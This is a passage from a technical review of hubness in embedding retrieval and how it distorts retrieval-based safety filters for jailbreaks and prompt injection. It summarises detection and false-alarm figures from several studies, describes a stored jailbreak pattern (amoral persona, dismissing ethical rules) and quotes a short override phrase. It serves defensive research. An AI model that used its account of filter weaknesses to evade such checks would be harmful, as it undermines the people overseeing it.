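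The architecture may not be the cause, because the open decoder-based models in the comparison also have longer embeddings, typically 1,024 to 4,096 numbers against 384 to 1,024. The evidence is also limited because several of the collections have very few queries. MS MARCO had 27 queries for 8.8 million passages, so at least 99.9% of the passages had a count of zero under any model. The pattern did not hold on ArguAna, which has the most result places per document, about 16, but it did hold on some other collections with a reasonable number, such as a medical one with about nine.

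Chang and colleagues used far more queries, 101,093 from Bing, on the same 8.8 million passages. They weighted each appearance by its rank in the top 100. The Gini coefficient was 0.399 for TCT-ColBERT, an embedding model, and 0.473 for BM25, a standard keyword method. By this measure, TCT-ColBERT spread its results more evenly across the passages than BM25 did.

However, these coefficients seem to exclude passages that no query retrieved. Chang and colleagues also divided the queries into 5,000 topics and calculated a coefficient for each. Each topic has about 20 queries, which together retrieve at most about 2,000 of the 8.8 million passages. Including the unretrieved passages would put the coefficient above 0.999, yet the reported averages are near 0.3. If the overall figures exclude the same passages, they measure inequality only among retrieved passages and give no information about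 antihubs. Within topics, TCT-ColBERT's average is slightly higher than BM25's (0.297 versus 0.288), which reverses their overall order.

### Image and audio encoders

*GICDM* has the most uniform measurements. It tested four image encoders on four collections each and one audio encoder on a music archive, using every item as a query and k = 5. Without hubness, the values in the last two columns would be just over 2% and under 1%.

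| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Places taken by the top 1% | Never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6% | 20–31% |
| InceptionV3 (images) | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9% | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 (images) | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5% | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 (images) | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1% | 20–26% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9% | 9% |

Hubness was at least twice the baseline for every combination of encoder and collection. DINOv3 has stronger hubness than its predecessor, DINOv2, on all four collections, so a newer encoder is not necessarily safer. The two encoders with the shortest embeddings have the least hubness, as the theory suggests, but the five encoders differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

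Scaling the embeddings to length 1 reduced the average share taken by the top 1% from 8.8% to 6.0% and the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%.

*MINER* (2026) tested search across images and text using SigLIP 2, a Google model that places both in one embedding space. The test ran 8,231 queries against 3,248 images, combining scores from several crops of each image and returning ten images per query. The average image appeared in about 25 result lists and the worst hub in 212. The skewness of these counts was 2.35, and 1.6% of the images never appeared.

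The 1.6% in *MINER* is not comparable to the 61.60% in *HypRAG*, because *MINER* had 25 result places per image and *HypRAG* had 0.7 per passage. With 25 places per image, essentially no image should be missing from the results by chance, so the roughly 50 missing images are real antihubs.

### What makes hubness stronger or weaker

Pooling matters in *HypRAG*, since the two HyTE-FH rows differ only in pooling method and have very different counts. *HypRAG* proposes that naive averaging in hyperbolic space pulls embeddings towards the centre, where hubs form, and it proves that this contraction happens. The proof does not explain the two worst results, because a classification token involves no such averaging and EucBERT does not use hyperbolic space. The version with the classification token was also a weaker model generally, scoring 49.3 on a broad embedding benchmark against 56.4 for the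 outward-weighted version. Many conventional encoders also use a classification token, but the 97.45% figure is no reason to expect the same collapse in them.

Anisotropy gives a collection a centre near which hubs can form. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and the queries' centroid c has length 0.7, so that two random queries have an average cosine of 0.49. If two items have cosines of 0.75 and 0.65 with the direction of c, then by the earlier formula x · c, their average cosines with the queries are 0.525 and 0.455, a difference of 0.07. If the rest of each embedding points in a random direction in 100 dimensions, an item's cosine varies by only about 0.05 from query to query. The first item will therefore appear in many more lists, whatever the queries are about.

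This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Rottach and colleagues cite earlier findings that effective language-model embeddings are often anisotropic. Anisotropy would fit their result for decoder-based models, but they do not show that it caused the result. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* separates the two influences by comparing raw vectors with centred and rescaled ones, but only on synthetic data.

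Queries and documents may also occupy different regions of the embedding space. A short question and a long passage differ in style even when they are about the same subject, and Rottach and colleagues note that documents outside the usual query region are harder to retrieve. The formula also implies that documents on the side facing the queries have an advantage for every query. The separation is especially clear in models that embed several kinds of media, where texts cluster apart from images or videos (the modality gap). An image that lies towards the text cluster would be closer than average to every text query. It is unclear how much of the hubness in these models comes from the gap.

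Noisy queries can make hubness much worse. *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested videos altered in 12 ways, including noise, fog, hidden objects and scrambled order, each at five levels of severity. When clean videos were used as queries, items appeared in the top 15 results about equally often. With random noise added, a few items dominated the results and accuracy collapsed. A plausible reason is that the same kind of damage shifts all the query embeddings in a similar direction, so items that lie in that direction are retrieved more often.

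Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to hubness, but noise also destroys information, which would reduce accuracy even if the counts stayed even. Their remedy rebalanced the counts and recovered some accuracy, but it retrained the query encoder as well as adjusting the scores, so the result does not show how much of the loss came from hubs. Misspelled or deliberately disguised messages might affect a text-based safety filter in a similar way, though that is an extrapolation from video.

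### Hubs as shortcuts in graph indexes

Hubs can also be useful. Many large systems search a graph in which each stored embedding has links to others nearby. The search starts at one item and repeatedly moves to linked items closer to the query. The most popular version, HNSW, adds sparse upper layers that let the search cover long distances quickly before it descends to the full graph.

Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, removed the upper layers and found almost no change in speed or accuracy on high-dimensional benchmarks of up to 100 million embeddings. The layers helped only on data with fewer than 32 dimensions. They argue that the layers add little in high dimensions because hubs already provide the long-distance routes. They recorded which items each search visited and labelled the most visited ones hubs. These hubs tended to link to one another,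 and searches passed through them mostly in the first 5–10% of their steps.

The pattern fits the geometry of hubness. On random normal data, visits became very uneven as dimension rose under Euclidean distance, but not under cosine similarity, which removes the centre from such data. Visits were also strongly uneven for real text, specifically MS MARCO queries embedded with a small Sentence-BERT model. Visits could also be uneven because items added early collect more links. Insertion order explained up to 25% of the variation in visits on random data under cosine similarity, but at most 0.5% on the real benchmarks where the researchers tested it.

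A visit is different from a k-occurrence, however, because a search can pass through a hub without returning it. Munyampirwa and colleagues did not calculate k-occurrences because doing so would have taken too much computation at that scale. More hubness also doesn't always make search faster. In *HypRAG*, the model with less hubness was about three times faster in an HNSW index than EucBERT, and it found 85.9% of the true top 50, compared with 79.5% for EucBERT. The models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from either study how much hubness is best for a graph. Even so, an operator who deletes hubs from a graph index should check that searches still find the right neighbours.

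### Measuring hubness in an index

An operator can measure hubness by counting k-occurrences over a large set of queries, using the search system's real settings and including items with a count of zero. The scikit-hubness package from Feldbauer and colleagues calculates both skewness and the Robin Hood index. It is sensible to report at least one measure of each end of the distribution and to read the most frequently retrieved items, since some may be blank or duplicated.

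The number of queries needed depends on the number of result places per item, kQ/m, where Q queries each return k results from a library of m items. If retrieval were random, the expected share of unretrieved items would be about e^(−kQ/m), which is 50% with 0.7 places per item, 0.7% with five and 0.005% with ten. A library of 500 examples searched with k = 5 needs 1,000 queries to reach ten places per item. Reaching that level may be impractical for millions of documents, and the operator should instead compare the results with the random baseline.

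Choosing queries is harder. *GICDM* uses the stored items as queries, which is convenient and shows the geometry of the collection but misses any difference between those items and real inputs. Artificial queries are also biased. Chang and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly sampled one or two words from the documents, while real queries tend to be longer. Such choices have a substantial effect, which is the subject of *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024).

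Some of this can be estimated without queries. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embedding geometry can predict which documents will be hard to retrieve before the index is built. Rottach and colleagues trained a classifier on the geometry around each document that distinguished the 100 most retrieved documents from the 100 least retrieved with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Because these were the extreme cases, such predictions are better suited to early warnings than to replacing the count.

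For a safety filter, it would make sense to keep separate counts of how often each example appears in the results for ordinary messages, known harmful messages, and noisy or disguised versions of both. A harmful example that never appears for ordinary messages may be working correctly, since it shouldn't match them, so harmful queries are needed to tell whether it is an antihub.

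## Filters that flag text close to a known harmful example

Some safety filters store only known harmful examples and flag any message that is close enough to one of them. These filters do not retrieve a fixed number of nearest examples, so a message that resembles none of the stored examples matches nothing. A few examples can still cause most of the false alarms if they lie unusually close to ordinary messages.

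### The maximum-similarity rule

Let f(x) be the embedding of a message x, scaled to length 1, and let C be the set of stored embeddings, also of length 1. The filter gives the message the score

s(x) = max f(x) · c, taken over all c in C

and flags it if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The dot product here equals the cosine similarity. Only the closest entry matters, so with τ = 0.70 a message with a cosine of 0.71 to one entry triggers an alarm even if it is far from all the others.

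Semantic caches, which reuse a language model's old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one, follow the same rule. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) counts a question as a match if its similarity to at least one stored question exceeds the threshold. A mistaken match in a cache gives the user a wrong answer, whereas one in a safety filter blocks an innocent message.

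The design is popular because it can catch reworded attacks, and an operator can add new examples without retraining a model. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) lists its weaknesses as new kinds of attack, attackers who deliberately avoid similarity to known examples, and the difficulty of setting the threshold. Jaiswal and colleagues tried such a filter against 74 long jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its safety rules), and the larger models still gave harmful answers to about 25–30% of them. The researchers did not run these prompts without a defence, so it is unclear how many the filter stopped.

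### A detector with 13,811 entries

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule most thoroughly. It examined whether a list of English attacks, called a codebook, could catch attacks in other languages. Its main embedding model, BGE-M3, is multilingual, so a Russian translation of an attack should have an embedding near that of the English original.

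They started with 15,237 unsafe examples from a public data set, Prompt-Injection-Safety, and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed text. They kept a prompt if at least one of two safety classifiers classified it as unsafe, which left 13,811 entries. This test is lenient, so some vague entries may remain. They say they chose τ on separate validation data to catch as many unsafe prompts as possible while flagging at most 1% of safe ones.

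One of the four test sets was a further sample of Prompt-Injection-Safety. Safe-Guard is another collection of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. JailbreakBench has 200 prompts on varied harmful and harmless subjects, and Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 covers a wide range of unsafe content. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the filter caught while flagging about 1% of safe ones. Ranges cover results from two translation programs. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

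| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | AUC, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 21.6–22.8% | 20.1–21.1% | 0.765–0.830 |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 82.9–85.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 78.5–82.3% | 0.977–0.993 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–18.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 0.661–0.719 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2–5.8% | 4.5–5.3% | 6.1–6.4% | 0.595–0.631 |

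The paper contains a second, lower set of AUC values for translated Safe-Guard prompts (0.847–0.884) and English JailbreakBench prompts (0.618). The values above agree with its detailed threshold results.

Translation made much less difference than the type of attack. The filter worked well on Safe-Guard, where attacks follow familiar templates, but missed about 95% of the unsafe prompts in Aegis. It also did poorly on Prompt-Injection-Safety, even though the codebook came from the same data set, so a lack of similar entries was not the main problem there. At a looser threshold of 0.725, the filter caught 78% of the English attacks but also flagged 28% of the safe prompts. Many safe prompts in this data set evidently lie almost as close to the codebook as the attacks do.

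### One threshold for different traffic

Even these results are probably optimistic. The English thresholds range from 0.68 for Safe-Guard to 0.81 for JailbreakBench and Aegis, so Alanova and colleagues evidently fitted a threshold to each test set. A working filter needs its threshold set before the messages arrive.

They also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. They seem to have used this value for English when testing codebook size, since the results fit those they report for nearby thresholds. With the full codebook, the filter flagged 1.8% of safe English prompts in Safe-Guard, 12% in Aegis, 55% in JailbreakBench and 80% in Prompt-Injection-Safety. The same filter can therefore rarely flag one kind of safe prompt but flag another kind too often to be usable.

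This affects the study's best practical result, an average cut of 96.2% in successful jailbreaks on Prompt-Injection-Safety. Judging from the reported counts, only 4 to 14 of the 500 unsafe prompts in each translated set got past the filter, so it must have caught more than 97% of them. That is far above the 20–23% it catches when it flags only about 1% of safe prompts. In English, the setting that caught 98% of attacks also flagged 80% of safe prompts, so the filter probably achieved the cut by blocking most prompts, safe or unsafe. On the other three datasets, the average cuts were 50.0% for Safe-Guard, 43.7% for JailbreakBench and 18.6% for Aegis.

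The language of the text also affects the scores. In the codebook-size test on Prompt-Injection-Safety, the false alarm rate was 80% for English but 29–46% for Arabic. English entries seem somewhat closer to any English text, regardless of its meaning.

The embedding model matters even more for the choice of τ. With another model, multilingual-e5-large, the filter flagged 99.5% of safe Aegis prompts in Google's Chinese translation at a threshold of 0.774, because almost every prompt had at least that cosine with some harmful entry. At 0.875, it flagged 0.8%. An operator who changes the embedding model must set the threshold from scratch.

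### How many entries cause each false alarm

The codebook-size tests also roughly indicate how many entries match each wrongly flagged prompt. On English Prompt-Injection-Safety, the full codebook flagged 80.1% of safe prompts, and a quarter of the codebook flagged 63.2%, which is 79% as many false alarms.

If every wrongly flagged prompt had matched exactly one entry, a random quarter of the codebook would have produced only 25% of the false alarms. For a prompt that matches M entries, the chance that a random quarter contains none of them is about 0.75^M. For that chance to average 21%, the wrongly flagged prompts must match at least 5.4 entries on average. The same calculation for Safe-Guard, where false alarms were rare, gives a minimum of 1.7. Both figures assume a random subset and an unchanged threshold.

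Deleting a single entry would therefore remove few of the false alarms on Prompt-Injection-Safety. The filter has hubs only if the same handful of entries match most of the safe prompts, and the calculation cannot distinguish this from each prompt matching a different handful.

No study appears to have measured hubness in a filter of this kind. Alanova and colleagues report how many safe prompts the filter flagged, but not which entries those prompts matched. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for hubs in the indexes of retrieval-augmented generation systems, which use top-k retrieval instead of a threshold. The argument that hubs occur in threshold filters therefore rests on geometry and evidence from other fields.

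### Storing attack patterns instead of prompts

A variant of the design stores a short description of each attack's method. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the strategies in a known jailbreak and combine them into a summary. One summary describes giving the model an amoral personality, dismissing ethical rules, using playful language and asking for harmful content in a template. A language model summarises each new message in the same way, and the filter compares that summary with the stored ones. An attack that uses the same method with a different story should still match.

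With a similarity threshold as the only test, this filter flagged 36.29% of harmless prompts, and 35.41% of attacks still succeeded. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult and included ordinary requests disguised as jailbreaks. The full system, which uses a second model call to judge each message after retrieval, flagged 2.18% of harmless prompts, and 5.71% of attacks succeeded.

An abstract entry ought to match many differently worded attacks, so it may also match more innocent messages. This is an inference, because Xiang and colleagues did not count matches per entry. Their other results favour abstraction, since false alarms rose from 2.18% to 22.07% when they kept the judge but stored and compared raw prompts. They did not test raw prompts with a threshold alone.

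### Whether a fixed distance prevents hubs

For embeddings of length 1, a cosine threshold τ is equivalent to a fixed Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2τ), or about 0.77 when τ = 0.70. The filter flags any message within this distance of at least one entry. Radovanović and colleagues consider this setting free of hubs, but they do not test the claim, and it is only partly reassuring.

It is true that no entry can gain matches merely by being the least distant item in the list. But some balls can contain far more messages than others. Aamari, Arias-Castro and Berenfeld (2021), in *From Graph Centrality to Data Depth*, describe what determines the number. They take a fixed point x and a random sample of n points in d dimensions, and count the sample points within a distance r of x. As n grows,

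count / (nωr^d) → f_r(x)

Here ωr^d is the volume of the ball and f_r(x) is the average density of the data inside it. They also show that if the data has a single symmetrical peak, f_r never increases as x moves away from the peak. So the point at the centre has at least as many neighbours as any other point, even though the distance is fixed.

In a filter, x is a harmful entry and the sample is the stream of innocent messages. An entry's false alarms depend on how many innocent messages fall inside its ball. The theorem applies to very large samples and does not show how uneven these counts are in high dimensions, but the earlier example of 10,000 normal points in 100 dimensions illustrates the unevenness. At a fixed distance of 11.3, a point at the average distance from the mean has about 5 neighbours, while a point two standard deviations closer to the mean has about 137, or nearly 30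 times as many. The ratio is much the same under top-5 retrieval.

If innocent messages and harmful entries form separate clusters, an entry's position relative to the innocent messages is what matters. A stored attack that consists of little more than "answer everything I ask from now on" resembles many ordinary instructions, while a long, specific request for a poison recipe probably does not.

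The closest measured parallel is the "lambs" of speaker verification, speakers who are easy to imitate, which appeared despite a fixed threshold. Doddington and colleagues cite a test on 1997 data in which different random selections of speakers changed the false alarm rate by a factor of nine at the same miss rate. They also found that vulnerability varied gradually across speakers, with no separate vulnerable class. *The relation of hubs to the Doddington zoo in speaker verification* (Schnitzer, Flexer and Schluter, 2013) later linked such speakers to hubs in high-dimensional data.

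### An example with ten generic entries

Suppose, using invented numbers, a filter has 1,000 entries and τ = 0.70. For 990 of them, the cosine similarity with innocent messages averages 0.30. For the other ten, which are more generic, it averages 0.45. The similarities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups.

An ordinary entry matches an innocent message only when their similarity is at least 5 standard deviations above its mean, since (0.70 − 0.30)/0.08 = 5. For a generic entry, 3.125 standard deviations are enough.

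| Entries | Chance of matching one innocent message | Expected matches in 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary entries | 0.00000029 each | 28 |
| 10 generic entries | 0.00089 each | 889 |

The ten generic entries make up 1% of the list and cause about 97% of the false alarms. The overall false alarm rate is only about 0.9%, so the filter would meet a 1% limit and the operator might never notice the problem. These figures don't account for the rare message that matches two entries.

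The result depends on how generic the ten entries are. With a mean similarity of 0.40, they would cause 76% of the false alarms, but with a mean of 0.35 they would cause only 18%. Real similarities may also have more or fewer extreme values than a normal distribution. Like the central item in the six-item example, a generic entry causes false alarms only if some messages are similar enough to it to reach the threshold.

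### How false alarms lead to missed attacks

A hub cannot displace a more useful entry here, as it can in top-k retrieval, because adding an entry to C can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. If an attack has a cosine of 0.75 with the right entry and 0.80 with a generic one, the generic entry appears in the log as the closest match, but the filter still flags the attack. This assumes exact search, since an approximate search may miss the closest entry.

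Generic entries can still cause missed attacks if the operator raises τ to reduce false alarms, because the higher τ applies to every entry. Calibration may raise τ automatically. A procedure that maximises detection while flagging at most 1% of safe messages will choose a higher τ if a few entries account for most of that 1%.

Generic entries also reduce the share of attacks that the filter can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose that each attack in the example is a variation on one stored entry, with all entries equally likely, and that its cosine with that entry has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.06. At τ = 0.70, the filter catches 91% of attacks. Without the ten generic entries, the operator could lower τ to about 0.643 for roughly the same number of false alarms and catch about 98%, even though 1% of attacks would be variations on the removed entries.

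In the codebook study, detection on Safe-Guard prompts translated into Russian by the open model M2M100 fell from 74.5% to 70.9% when the codebook grew from three-quarters of its entries to all of them. Adding entries cannot lower detection if the threshold stays fixed. The lower figure matches the paper's result elsewhere for τ = 0.70, so the threshold was probably higher for the full codebook.

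### Removing entries or changing their thresholds

Continuing the example, the operator could raise τ for the whole list, delete the ten generic entries or raise τ for those ten alone.

| Setting | False alarms in 100,000 innocent messages | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.70 for all entries | 917 | 91% |
| τ = 0.77 for all entries | 32 | 57% |
| Delete the ten, keep τ = 0.70 | 28 | 90% |
| τ = 0.77 for the ten, 0.70 for the rest | 60 | 90.5% |

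Raising the threshold for every entry is by far the worst choice here, because it weakens 990 entries that caused almost no trouble. Deleting a generic entry appears to miss few attacks only because the example spreads attacks evenly over the entries. The entry may describe the most common attack, and deleting it could let many attacks through. Giving the entry a separate threshold seems safer because it still catches close copies of the attack. This is a simple form of score correction, equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from that entry's similarity scores.

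Caching systems already do something similar. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* recommends higher thresholds for certain types of content. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes caches that update a stored prompt's record whenever it is the nearest neighbour of a new prompt, adding the similarity between the two and whether the old answer was correct. A safety team could record confirmed attacks and false alarms for each entry and use that history to set the entry's threshold.

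A record that lists only the closest entry for each match omits any other entries that also matched. If a wrongly flagged message matches five entries, the second may still flag it after the operator raises the threshold of the first. The operator should log every entry whose threshold a message reaches, then rerun innocent messages after each change.

False alarms are also too rare to identify generic entries quickly. In the example, a generic entry has a 64% chance of causing no false alarms in a test with 500 innocent messages. Its average similarity to innocent messages identifies it much sooner. With 500 independent messages, the standard error of that average is about 0.004, so a mean of 0.45 is easy to distinguish from 0.30. By the formula from the discussion of central positions, this average is the dot product of the entry with the centroid of the innocent messages, so checking a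 whole list takes little computation.

An entry can have a low average similarity to innocent messages and still be close to a small group of them. A stored threat about killing someone, for example, might match questions about how to kill a Python process while remaining far from everything else. Checking each entry's highest similarities to innocent messages, as well as its average, can help find such entries.

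## Filters that retrieve labelled examples before deciding

Another kind of retrieval-based safety filter stores safe examples as well as harmful ones and uses top-k retrieval, which always returns a fixed number of examples, however distant they are. Safe examples help with borderline inputs. For example, a stored question about killing a Python process can help the filter recognise a similar question as harmless. But because the number of results is fixed, each hub retrieved displaces another example, which doesn't happen in a threshold filter.

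Some of these filters decide by a vote among the retrieved examples. Others show the examples to a language model, which makes the decision.

### Deciding by vote

In the simplest version, the filter finds the k stored examples nearest to an input and gives the input their most common label. With k = 5, three harmful examples are enough to flag an input. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, lists RigorLLM as a filter that uses nearest neighbours.

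Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a more elaborate system from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A model first turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system embeds this summary and retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts as a vote only if the post is at least that similar to it. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human.

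The test posts concerned hostility between men and women, and moderators had labelled each one with one of four levels of risk. Averaged over the levels, precision (the share of posts given a label that were given it correctly) was 84.6%, and recall (the share of posts that should have a label that were given it) was 83.9%. New exemptions then changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. With updated labels in the library and no retraining, precision was 82.9% and recall was 82.8%.

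Giving each case its own threshold limits the damage from generic cases, but the system applies the thresholds only after it has chosen the 16 nearest cases. If a hub misses its threshold, its vote is not counted, but it still takes up one of the 16 places and may shut out a seventeenth case that would have qualified. This follows from the order of the steps, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often it happens.

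### Deciding with a language model

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system from Meta that checks prompts for image generators and similar products. It retrieves the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples, each with a short explanation of its label. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then uses the prompt and the four examples to estimate the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

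The library came from CoPro, a collection of unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites. Chen and colleagues clustered the training prompts on each subject and kept the central prompt from each cluster, which gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. Central prompts are the most likely to be hubs in the original data. It is unclear whether they remain hubs in the smaller library, because the study did not count how often each example was retrieved.

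The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On CoPro's 16,344 test prompts, Class-RAG and a similar Llama model without retrieval both scored 1.000. Retrieval helped somewhat on prompts disguised with typing errors, extra spaces and other changes. Over the original prompts and eight disguised versions, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the model without retrieval averaged 0.908.

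Updating the library made a much larger difference on two unfamiliar data sets. Unsafe Diffusion has 1,008 test prompts, and I2P++ has 20,879, combining unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions. Chen and colleagues added examples from separate parts of both data sets to the library without retraining the model. The table shows the average score, again over original and disguised prompts, as they added examples.

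| Examples added | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the improvement on I2P++, so new examples can change a filter's decisions. However, the test was favourable because the added examples came from the same sources as the test prompts. Every safe prompt in I2P++ was also a photo caption, so a few captions labelled safe might have taught the model to pass anything that looked like a caption. An operator who adds one example of a new harm does not have these advantages.

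### When every place must be filled

One sample input in *Class-RAG* is a description of a clock tower with spaces inserted into the words. The four examples retrieved for it describe an old man telling stories, another old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a laughing child. The storyteller example is labelled "unsafe", apparently by mistake, and has what seems to be an error message in place of an explanation. There is no evidence that these four examples are hubs, but when no stored example is close to an input, an example can be retrieved just because it is generally central in the embedding space.

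Retrieving irrelevant examples may be worse than retrieving none. In a separate experiment, Class-RAG averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no retrieved examples and 0.235 with four from the original CoPro library. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.932 without examples and 0.914 with them.

A few hubs can ruin a vote if they appear together. Tomašev and Mladenić give an extreme case in *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs*. They classified 2,731 images into three categories by a vote of the five nearest neighbours, with only 21.2% accuracy. A file error had given five images from a small category embeddings of all zeros, and these had become hubs. Removing them raised accuracy to about 90%. Identical embeddings are equally far from any query, so when one of the five was among the nearest neighbours, the other four probably were too.

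Near-duplicates can cause a milder version of this problem. Lu and colleagues varied the share of near-duplicates in their library while keeping its size at 40,000 cases. The average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) across the four labels fell from 83.8% with no near-duplicates to 69.5% with 75% near-duplicates. The latter library still held 17,240 distinct clusters of cases but did worse than a library of only 5,000 cases, which scored 72.3%, so lost variety cannot explain the whole drop. Groups of similar cases probably filled many lists together and outvoted more relevant ones.

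### Bad k-occurrences

A hub does no harm to a vote if its label is right for the inputs that retrieve it. Radovanović and colleagues therefore split each item's k-occurrence into good and bad appearances:

N_k(x) = GN_k(x) + BN_k(x)

BN_k(x) is the number of bad k-occurrences of x, in which its label differs from the query's, and GN_k(x) is the number in which the labels match. The overall share of bad occurrences is the sum of BN_k over all items divided by the total number of result places.

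Across the 50 data sets that Radovanović and colleagues studied, with k = 10, the share of bad occurrences had a rank correlation of −0.08 with skewness and 0.03 with intrinsic dimensionality, so data sets with stronger hubness did not tend to have more label mismatches. The share depended much more on whether the labels followed the clusters in the data. It had a correlation of 0.85 with the fraction of same-cluster pairs of points that had different labels.

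Within each data set, they also calculated how closely the items' bad counts followed their total counts. The table shows both results for five of the data sets.

| Data set | Skewness | Share of bad occurrences | Correlation of bad and total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish, 29 classes) | 0.277 | 80.4% | 0.934 |
| Gisette (handwritten digits) | 1.967 | 4.5% | 0.367 |
| Spambase emails | 1.916 | 13.9% | 0.401 |
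| Newsgroup posts | 1.980 | 52.4% | 0.701 |
| Film reviews | 8.796 | 39.8% | 0.790 |

Gisette, Spambase and the newsgroup posts have almost the same skewness but very different shares of bad occurrences. Abalone has hardly any hubness but the largest share of bad occurrences of all.

The last column correlates moderately (0.39) with intrinsic dimensionality, so bad occurrences tend to concentrate more in hubs when the data has more dimensions. It correlates much more strongly (0.82) with the overall share of bad occurrences. This is partly trivial, because if 80% of all appearances are bad, an item's bad count will almost inevitably rise with its total count.

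### Whether hubs cause errors or only gather them

These results suggest that hubness mostly concentrates label mismatches in a few items rather than creating them. This concentration can still change the number of wrong decisions, because a vote can be correct despite some mismatches. Suppose k = 5 and 20% of all retrieved results carry the wrong label, an average of one per list.

- If one bad hub takes a single place in every list, the other four examples outvote it and the filter makes no errors.
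- If the wrong labels fall at random, they form a majority in 5.8% of lists.
- If three bad hubs always appear together in a third of the lists, the filter is wrong a third of the time.

The share of bad occurrences is the same in all three cases, so an operator can infer little about accuracy from it without also knowing which hubs appear together.

Radovanović and colleagues tested the effect on decisions by reducing the votes of bad hubs. They gave each item the weight

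w(x) = exp(−(BN_k(x) − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bad counts. An item with an average bad count has a weight of 1, and one that is three standard deviations above average has a weight of 0.05. This generally improved accuracy on the six data sets they show. Tomašev and Mladenić later applied the same weights to 20 data sets, and average accuracy rose from 69.8% to 75.4%. The weights leave the retrieved lists unchanged, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that bad hubs cause some wrong decisions.

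But with the five blank images, the weights raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 27.1%. If all five voting examples are equally bad hubs, reducing their votes by the same factor doesn't change which label wins.

Bad hubs can also be useful for training support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes. Radovanović and colleagues found that removing the items with the most bad occurrences reduced these classifiers' accuracy more than removing items at random. Such items often lie near the boundary and help to locate it. An operator who trains a classifier on the same examples should be wary of deleting the bad hubs. Nielsen and colleagues say that researchers have worked on reducing hubness but paid little attention to whether it is always a nuisance.

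### Hubs from the smaller class

Harmful messages are a minority of what most filters process. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% unsafe.

Tomašev and Mladenić found that hubs can cause a smaller class to crowd out a larger one, the reverse of the usual worry about uneven classes. They took five collections of ImageNet photographs, with three to seven categories each, and removed images from the smaller categories until the largest held between 52% and 82% of each collection. With k = 5, category size had a correlation of −0.76 with the rate of bad occurrences, so smaller categories tended to produce worse hubs.

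The collection with seven categories had 2,671 images. Its largest category held 52% of them but supplied almost none of the worst bad hubs. Another category, with 17% of the images, wrongly attracted about 474 images, including 201 from the largest category. The largest category wrongly attracted only 286.

This is to be expected if a hub appears for inputs regardless of their content, because the labels of those inputs will then match the overall mix. On traffic like the Bluesky sample, a hub labelled harmful would be wrong in 97.3% of its appearances and a hub labelled safe in 2.7%. Extending the photograph results to safety filters is an inference that no study here tested. In the photograph tests, each collection supplied both the examples and the queries, whereas a filter's library may be half harmful even if its traffic is almost entirely harmless.

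Label imbalance in the library can still weaken the filter. Lu and colleagues changed the ratio between the most and least common labels in their library from 1:1 to 8:1 without changing the test posts, and recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Too few harmful examples can cause a filter to miss harmful content. Balancing the library addresses that shortage, but not the false alarms that a few harmful hubs can cause.

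### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a library has 1,000 entries and receives 10,000 queries, 9,700 harmless and 300 harmful. If each query retrieves five entries (k = 5), there are 50,000 retrievals, an average of 50 per entry.

One entry, H, is a vague instruction labelled harmful. It appears in 2,000 lists, 40 times the average. The queries that retrieve it have the same mix as the traffic, with 1,940 harmless and 60 harmful, so H has 1,940 bad k-occurrences. Assume that each other place in a list independently holds a harmful example with a probability of 10% for harmless queries and 70% for harmful ones.

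If H is not in the list, a harmless query gets a harmful majority only when at least three of its five retrieved examples are harmful by chance, which happens 0.86% of the time. If H is in the list, only two of the other four need to be harmful, and the rate rises to 5.23%. The table compares three ways of treating H.

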